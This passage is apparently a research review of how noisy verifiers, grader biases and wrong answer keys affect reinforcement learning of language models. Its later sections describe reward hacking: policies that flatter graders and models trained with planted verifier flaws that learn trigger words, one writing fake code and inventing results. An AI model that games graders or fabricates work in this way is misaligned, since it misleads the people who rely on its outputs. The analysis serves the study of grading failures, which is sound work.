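Researchers had already seen neural networks learn from very noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The classifiers still identified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

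Since there are ten digits, about ten of the 100 random labels added for each correct one are right by luck. The correct digit therefore gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each other digit gets about 10, so with enough images a model can learn which digit is correct. Rolnick and colleagues found that the training set has to grow as the share of correct labels falls.

The classifier had an advantage over a language model in reinforcement learning because its training set contained the right answer for every kind of image, however diluted. The language model has to produce a right answer itself before any grader can reward that answer.

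### When right answers are rare

Suppose a verifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate. If the policy solves half its problems, then out of 1,000 outputs the verifier accepts 450 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so 90% of rewarded outputs are correct. If the policy solves 1% of its problems, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct outputs and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of rewarded outputs are correct. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.8 in both cases.

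At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight outputs contain no right output (0.99⁸). A perfect verifier would give every output in these groups a zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them. The noisy verifier accepts at least one wrong output in about 57% of these groups, and GRPO then makes an update based only on noise. GRPO reinforces a single accepted wrong answer as strongly as it would a single right one.

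These updates cancel on average, because every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, but the cancellation takes many outputs. El Mansouri and colleagues show that random errors multiply GRPO's average update by

α = J × √(s(1 − s)) / √(q(1 − q))

where s is the success rate and q is the share of outputs the verifier accepts. The formula assumes groups large enough to give a stable standard deviation. The same number α is also the correlation between the given and the true reward. As a rough rule, a training run needs 1/α² times as many outputs as it would with perfect grades to estimate the update with equal precision.

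| Success rate | Rewarded outputs that are right | Groups of eight with no right output | Updates that come from such groups | Outputs needed, relative to perfect grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 50% | 43% | 31% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 8% | 92% | 88% | 15 times |

At a 1% success rate, nearly 90% of updates come from groups with no correct answer, mostly because of false positives. For 90% of rewarded outputs to be correct again, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

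A policy that rarely succeeds improves slowly even with perfect grades. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, the success rate rises about 130 times more slowly at 1% than at 50% with perfect grades, and about 400 times more slowly with this verifier. The right approach may also disappear before it gets established. Rad and colleagues compare the chance fluctuations from small groups to genetic drift, in which a rare but useful gene can die out by luck. They also point out that if the policy never produces a right answer, reward cannot strengthen one.

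### What the experiments found

Experiments with language models give very different impressions of how much random error matters. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and, for 40% of the questions, flipped the reward of every answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% flips, where J is zero, training collapsed.

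Gupta and Joshi also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that was weaker at mathematics to begin with, and report that its training collapsed when 30% of the grades were flipped. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicted slower learning, not collapse.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that inverting the grades of whole groups did less harm in their experiments than inverting those of single outputs. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. On 90 other problems, the model averaged 48.7% before training, and its best score with clean grades was 90.0%. The best score was 89.1% when they inverted all the test results for 10% of groups, 86.4% when they did so for 10% of individual outputs, and 85.4% when they inverted 10% of individual test results. GLM4 9B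 showed the same pattern, with losses of 0.5 points for whole groups and 3.9 for single outputs.

Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Whole-group flips had more runs, and average performance late in training stayed within a point of the clean result up to a 20% flip rate, though the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance fell clearly. Plesner and colleagues also tried whole-group flips on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting. The model scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% flips.

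El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses, ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points, when they flipped the grades of individual outputs. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH).

| Experiment | What the researchers flipped | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.85 | 72.02 |
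| Plesner, Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Plesner, Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of outputs | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| El Mansouri, Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% of wrong and 20% of right outputs | 0.7 | 52.24 | 39.49 |
| El Mansouri, Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% of wrong and 40% of right outputs | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
| El Mansouri, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% of wrong and 50% of right outputs | 0.1 | 65.69 | 34.98 |

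### Why the losses differ so much

J alone does not predict how many points a model loses. Qwen2.5-7B lost four points at J = 0.2, while Qwen3-4B lost almost 13 at J = 0.7.

One reason is whether the noise flips a whole group's grades together or each output's grade separately. Plesner and colleagues show that if all the accept-or-reject grades in a group flip together, every GRPO advantage changes sign but keeps its size. With a 10% flip rate, the policy gets the correct update 90% of the time and its exact opposite 10% of the time. If a group contains eight wrong answers, the flip turns eight zeros into eight ones, and the policy still learns nothing because the grades are all equal. Whole-group flips therefore never produce updates that are pure noise. Single-output flips do, and these updates dominate when right answers are rare. They also occur when every answer is right. In a group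 of eight right answers, a 10% false negative rate pushes the policy away from at least one of them in 57% of cases. This may explain why single-output flips did more harm in the Python experiment, where the trained models passed nearly nine tests in ten.

Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, that flipping single outputs would only thin out the rewards and slow training a little, so they flipped whole questions. They also used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong and their rewards flip, PPO can reinforce all of them. The argument about sign changes therefore explains the results of Plesner and colleagues better than those of Lv and colleagues.

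The effect of noisy grades also depends on the training set-up. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty and trained until scores levelled off, so a slower run had time to catch up. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and both can turn slower learning into a lower final score. Their main runs also omitted clipping, which stops an output from contributing to an update once its probability has changed by a set amount. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy grades by about six points. Some of the loss therefore comes from the algorithm as well as the grades.

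The harm from random errors also depends on what the model can do before training. It is smallest when right answers are common from the start, or when the model needs only a little training to show an ability it already has. That would fit the difference between Qwen and Llama in Lv and colleagues' experiments, but it also raises doubts about what the Qwen results measure.

### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

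In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, improved substantially on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi give the gain as 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. The gain is unexpected because J is zero when rewards are random, so the policy should not improve.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far a word's probability can rise in one step. This limit seldom affects words that are already very likely, because they have little room to rise. Random rewards combined with clipping therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in Python-like code, and on these problems that habit correlates with correct answers. On this account, the random rewards carry no information about mathematics,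 and a model with less useful habits would gain little.

A different explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen the test problems during its original training. To check this, the researchers created new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on them. With random rewards, it stayed at its initial level or made small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format. With inverted rewards, its performance collapsed quickly. On these new problems, the model behaved much as the theory of J predicts. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 0.6 points.

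The explanations can all be partly true. According to each, some of Qwen's improvement on familiar mathematics problems comes from abilities the model already had, which even a useless reward can bring out. Lv and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded their own model for phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. It peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than two points below the run with 40% flips, before its answers grew too long and its score fell. They conclude that the model learned little new knowledge from the reward.

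This limits how far we can generalise from the 72.02%. If a reward that ignores correctness does almost as well, we can learn little from the result with 40% flips about how noise affects a model that has to learn something it cannot yet do. Training on tasks at the edge of human knowledge is meant to teach models such new abilities.

*Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI research group, disputes the claim that training on supposedly all-wrong answer keys lowers performance by only 5%. Some of the answers in those keys may be right. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang (2026) built a wrong answer key from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the entries were correct, and that training on entirely wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by nine points. Errors stored in a fixed dataset also differ from fresh random errors, because they recur each time the question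 comes up in training.

### Correcting the update

If a developer knows the two error rates, simple algebra can undo the average effect of the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each given reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

The backward correction adjusts rewards so that grading errors cancel out on average. If the grader rejects 10% of right outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. A right output then earns 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.

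But the formula gives 1.125 to every answer the verifier accepted, including the wrong ones. Once the group average is subtracted, the correction only divides every advantage by J, which enlarges the signal and the noise equally. This helps when training uses a KL penalty, because it restores the balance between the reward and the penalty, but it adds no information about the outputs. When J is small, the division can make training unstable. In standard GRPO the correction has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step, and El Mansouri and colleagues estimate what the standard deviation would have been without noise.

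Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false negative rate b. It weights accepted outputs by b and rejected outputs by b − 1, or +0.1 and −0.9 when b = 0.1. A right output is then accepted 90% of the time and rejected 10% of the time, so its average weight is zero. A wrong output has an average weight of −J. The policy therefore learns by avoiding wrong answers, and the expected update still points in the correct direction. They report that both corrections brought models close to their noise-free results on mathematics, and that the forward version was more stable under heavy noise.

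Both methods require measured error rates. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier, an AI model, and count how many it accepts. This assumes that the second verifier is right and that the answers the first one accepted are correct. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 1,494 GSM8K problems, changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted the mistakes of the reward models they wanted to use. One accepted 2% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. But a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the false positive rate during training could be higher.

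With these estimates, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.52% to 59.21% on GSM8K, the largest gain in the runs that used real reward models. Other results suggest caution about gains of a few points. In one comparison with standard GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.47% without correction, 72.82% with only the reward formula above, and 79.12% when the researchers also adjusted the standard deviation. According to their algebra, the first two methods produce the same advantages, so the 3.65-point gap between them must come from chance or software details. That gap is larger than the 2.65-point gain from the full method.

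### More outputs, or more grades for each

More outputs add information. At 50% success, the verifier with 10% errors in each direction needs only 1.6 times as many outputs as a perfect one to provide the same information, which a developer with cheap automated grades can afford. At 1% success, it needs about 15 times as many. Developers can avoid much of this extra sampling by training on problems of medium difficulty, where Rad and colleagues find that learning is fastest, but that only postpones the hard problems. More training steps also do not remove the loss caused by a KL penalty.

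The alternative is to grade the same output more than once. The following table shows the effect when 1% of outputs are right and each grade independently has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | J | Rewarded outputs that are right | Grades per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 8% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 26% | 3 |
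| Majority of nine | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.998 | 92% | 9 |
| Reward only after three acceptances in a row | 0.1% | 27% | 0.73 | 88% | 1.13 |

The last rule grades every output once and rechecks only those that pass. Since the first grade rejects about 89% of outputs, the rechecks add only 13% to the amount of grading. The rule rejects more than a quarter of the right answers and has a lower J than a single grade, yet it cuts the number of outputs needed from 15 times to 1.6 times the number needed with perfect grades. On tasks where success is rare, it is therefore better to use extra grades to confirm apparent successes than to spread them evenly across all outputs.

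All of this depends on the errors being independent. Running a program a second time adds no information if it always gives the same verdict on the same output, and acceptance by three experts is hardly better than acceptance by one if they share the mistake that lets a wrong answer through.

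## In what directions do human graders err together?

Human graders tend to favour answers that are long, confident, agreeable or well presented, and they overlook flaws that take time or specialist knowledge to find. Adding experts to a panel cannot remove a mistake that they all make. Each tendency is fairly weak in a single comparison, but majority voting magnifies it. If graders comparing two equally good answers each independently pick the longer one 57% of the time, a majority of 101 graders will pick it about 92% of the time.

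### Longer answers

A longer answer often covers more points, so a hurried grader can take length as a sign of thoroughness. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

In everyday preference data, human graders favour longer answers only modestly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which an AI annotator told to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, where chance would give 50%. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Length can also count against an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers preferred longer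 answers only up to the point where they became repetitive. In the Chinese preference data of *Cheems* (2025), people tended to prefer the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

Professional graders also respond to length. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge work on 30 legal tasks. An AI model had written the outputs under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two outputs directly, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But the outputs intended to be better were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to make them longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' original preference exceeded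 chance.

That estimate assumes extra length helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, a share above one half means the lawyers chose the excellent output less than half the time when it was shorter. Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias, because good legal work may need extra length to deal with exceptions. A longer version of a weak memo may also be better.

When the lawyers in the same study scored outputs against a detailed rubric instead of comparing them directly, the output of higher intended quality scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Direct comparison looks much more accurate, but part of its advantage may come from how the lawyers responded to the outputs' length.

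### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction that made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a smaller sample themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

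| Tone of the output | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite order. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, these rates imply that they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious outputs, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones. These shares are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs per tone and were testing their own hypothesis. The researchers suggest that cautious outputs contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

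AISI notes that people can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence and crispness, even without sharing the expert's knowledge. This works when experts who are unsure also sound unsure. A language model can write in an authoritative tone whenever it is instructed to, so its tone is weak evidence of whether it is right.

Confidence affected overall ratings as well as error counts. People's ratings of an answer's assertiveness and its overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The influence may run both ways, since a grader who likes an answer may also rate it as more assertive.

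### Agreement with the user

Chatbot users often state an opinion when they ask a question, and a sycophantic answer endorses that opinion, right or wrong. In much preference data, the annotator is the user or plays the part of one, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the grader.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used these features to predict which answer the annotator preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

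Agreement is an error only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI model to label the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, its labels matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

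| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. The clearest sign of a harmful bias is the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as when a user wants approval for having treated a friend badly. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from five countries to study diverse values, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. If so, a developer can reduce the bias by changing who the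 annotators are and how they are asked.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the bias as a tendency to endorse whatever stance the user signals, rather than a particular side of a debate. The bias can therefore raise an answer's score under one prompt and lower it under another, so a developer cannot remove the bias by adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each opinion.

Graders can also reward agreement with views that the user never mentioned. On a technical question, specialists may all favour the same wrong answer because they learned the same mistaken theory.

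### Polished form and factual accuracy

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs and another group to rate the same outputs for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text, which are harder to notice than a refusal, lowered it much less.

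Asking graders to rate accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem, because their general impression of an answer can affect the specific grades. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The mismatch did not make the answer's facts any less correct, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the question, but crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers.

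Doctors do better when they can assess the content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers and also scored each for accuracy and harmlessness. The clinicians chose the answer they scored as less accurate in 2.1% of cases, and the one they scored as more harmful in 4.0%. The preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39.0% of cases and no less harmful in 46.0%, but most of these were ties, and it is reasonable to choose between two equally safe answers on other grounds.

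The researchers also tested how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness alone scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The two separate scores add up to far more than the combined score, so the two groups of features overlap substantially. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety in medicine, since an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. The evidence that these clinicians put style before safety is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

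But the low rate of contradictions may also understate the problem, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores. If the clinician misses a mistake because the answer is well written, the answer wins the comparison and also gets a high score for accuracy, so no contradiction appears. Finding such cases takes a second check by someone with more time or knowledge, like the one Hosking and colleagues did.

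### Why hard tasks make shared errors worse

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, showed five crowdworkers an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The crowdworkers could not use the internet to check the facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise, as measured by the probability an AI model assigned to it being true.

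A simple model shows why this happens even to sensible graders. Measure an output's quality and its polish in standard deviations from the average, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. A grader checks the substance, but this check has a typical error of τ, which grows with the difficulty of the task. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the grader's best guess at the quality is

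grade = k × (result of the check) + (1 − k) × ρ × polish

where k = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²). When the check is exact, k is 1 and polish has no influence. As the check gets worse, k falls towards 0 and polish counts for more. The following table assumes that ρ is 0.5. Its last column gives the average grade of an output that is of average quality but two standard deviations more polished than usual. The correct grade is 0.

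| Typical error of the check (τ) | Weight on the check | Weight on polish | Typical spread between graders | Average grade of the polished output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The error that all graders share, b in the earlier notation, is more than three times as large on the hardest task as on the easiest. Their individual errors are smaller on the hardest task, so they disagree slightly less. This happens because each grader gives little weight to an unreliable check and more weight to polish, which all of them can see. A developer who looks only at agreement could conclude that the hardest task has the better grades.

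The model also explains why training in the same field matters. Graders with different backgrounds might rely on different signs, such as the citations, the notation or the layout, and some of their errors would cancel out. Graders who learned from the same teachers and textbooks are likely to trust the same signs to a similar degree, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

AI verifiers can lose accuracy on hard tasks in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without an answer key, went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing them became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

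### Wrong answer keys

A program that grades outputs against an answer key ignores their length and tone. But a person wrote the key, and a mistake in it affects every grade for that question.

The effect on a single question follows from the formula for Youden's J. If the key is wrong and the program accepts only answers that match it, the program rejects every right answer, and the false negative rate is 1. The false positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that happen to match the key. This gives

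J = 1 − a − 1 = −a

If the answer key is wrong and the policy never gives the key's answer, every output scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes gives that answer, J is negative and the grades favour the wrong answer. This is most likely when the key contains a mistake that experts commonly make, because a model that learned from experts' writing may well make it too. If 10% of questions have wrong keys and the rest are graded correctly, J averages about 0.9, which can hide the fact that it is zero or negative on each affected question.

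Audits have found many errors in well-known test sets. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published an update to FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up at least 16% of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the problems that models usually solve.

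The tests for SWE-bench Verified can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker looked for software changes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the problems it tried. Gupta and Joshi also report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, an older set of programming exercises, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

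FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and HumanEval are evaluation sets, so their errors distort a model's score but don't change the model. But developers write many training questions in much the same way, with an expert's answer or a set of tests as the standard. There is little reason to expect fewer errors in training sets, since they are usually larger, which leaves less time to check each question. Direct evidence comes from PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions that developers use to train reward models. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of its labels are wrong.

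A wrong answer key can also mislead the people who check it. A reviewer who sees the official answer before solving the problem may look for reasons it is right. Solving a hard problem independently may take days, and another expert may make the same mistake as the author.

### What AI judges inherit, and what they add

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two kinds of AI judge that developers use, reward models and general-purpose language models that follow written grading instructions. The researchers used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models.

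The four reward models preferred the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs. The researchers traced this preference to the human choices the models had learned from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

Bradley–Terry training can turn such a tendency into a rule. If people choose the list 65.5% of the time when everything else is equal, the fitted model scores the list 0.64 points higher. It then ranks the list first in every such pair, although people chose the other response about a third of the time. For lists, however, the reward models stayed fairly close to human taste. People usually preferred lists in the controlled pairs too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases.

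The reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where they contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, but +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model. This may be because jargon often appears in knowledgeable answers. A person can reward the knowledge and ignore the jargon, while a reward model trained only on the person's choice may learn to reward both. Human preferences that were reasonable in context can thus produce a systematic error in the model that imitates them.

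The general-purpose judges also favored flattery, choosing the answer that flattered or agreed with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found a similar bias in the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments. It scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but it still favored the endorsement for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 drafts using the scores of a similar reward model.

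Grading instructions can introduce the same bias without any human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI judge to turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, and some of the criteria rewarded deference to the user or penalised disagreement. The researchers deliberately searched for values that would have this effect, so the result shows that a well-meant instruction can introduce the bias but not how often it does.

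AI judges also make mistakes that people rarely make. *Cheems* found that GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while human annotators showed no significant position preference. Gupta and Joshi describe tests that gave judges a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Both are older models, but the tests did not show that a larger judge would be safer.

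Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. In the earlier formula for correlated graders, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent votes.

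## What happens when a model is trained against systematic errors?

When graders assess a fixed set of answers, a shared mistake can do only limited harm. If they overrate flattery and one answer in twenty is flattering, the mistake distorts one grade in twenty. In training, the policy responds to the grades, and it may learn to flatter every time. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing the task well. The argument for expecting it has four steps:

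1. Outputs with some recognisable property, such as flattery, get a higher given reward R than they deserve.
2. The policy sometimes produces outputs with that property.
3. Training makes outputs with a high R more common.
4. The property therefore spreads, even if it lowers the true reward R*.

### How an error spreads

Suppose a verifier accepts every right output, and also accepts any output that contains a certain word, right or wrong. An output with this trigger word always earns a reward of 1. Of the outputs without it, a share s are right, so these earn s on average. The word therefore raises the expected reward by

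1 − s

which is never negative. If the policy gets 90% of its ordinary outputs right, the word is worth only 0.1, but if it gets 5% right, the word is worth 0.95. The harder the task, the more the policy gains from the trigger.

The formula does not depend on u, the share of outputs containing the trigger word that are right. Training can therefore spread the word whether u is high or low, but once nearly every output contains it, the policy's true success rate is close to u. When every output contains the word, they all earn 1, all the advantages are zero, and the policy stops learning.

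### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors of this kind into the arithmetic checker described earlier. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They set the difficulty so that each model answered about 20% of questions correctly before training and about 90% after training with a perfect verifier. Training lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives the share of correct answers on a separate test of 500 sums.

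| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
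| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with reward errors can lead to a delay, a plateau or a collapse. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run without errors but ends near it. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls during training. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still well behind in two of these runs when training ended. Systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

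The run with the 10% tolerance stalled early. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all outputs received the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

A model that plateaued could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts at each sum, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" error got at least one right for 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% after clean training. After training with the "python" error, it did so for only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training. However, Qwen's plateaus may reflect less learning than they seem to, because the untrained model scored 53.3% on a single attempt when the researchers made its choice of words less random.

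### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

Each model learned a whole way of answering that goes with its trigger word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. The model trained on "Certainly" began with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The model trained on "python" wrote Python-like code that it couldn't run and made up the result, giving −33.054 for a problem whose answer is 79.637.

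Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Take the outputs that contain a pattern t, work out the advantage that each would have had with perfect grades, and average:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

In the earlier example of eight answers with two right, each right answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the eight contain a pattern and two of those three are right, C is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96. If all three are wrong, C is −0.58. A positive value means outputs with the pattern are better on average than the rest.

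To test whether this number predicts the result of training, the researchers looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained OLMo's outputs. They trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one, each time accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

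| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompanied good work led to plateaus, whether or not they were common at first. "Reason step by step", a common phrase that accompanied bad work, led to collapse. The phrase was in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as closely tied to bad work but half as common, and the policy learned to do the sums without it.

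A model can learn to answer correctly before it learns to use a rare trigger. With four outputs per question, a phrase that appears in 6% of outputs is absent from nearly four in five groups, so most updates reward only right answers. As the policy improves, s rises and the trigger's benefit, 1 − s, shrinks. Each phrase had only one run, so the figures for each are uncertain. The result also implies that a developer cannot judge an error only by how often it occurs before training.

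### A narrower error can do more harm

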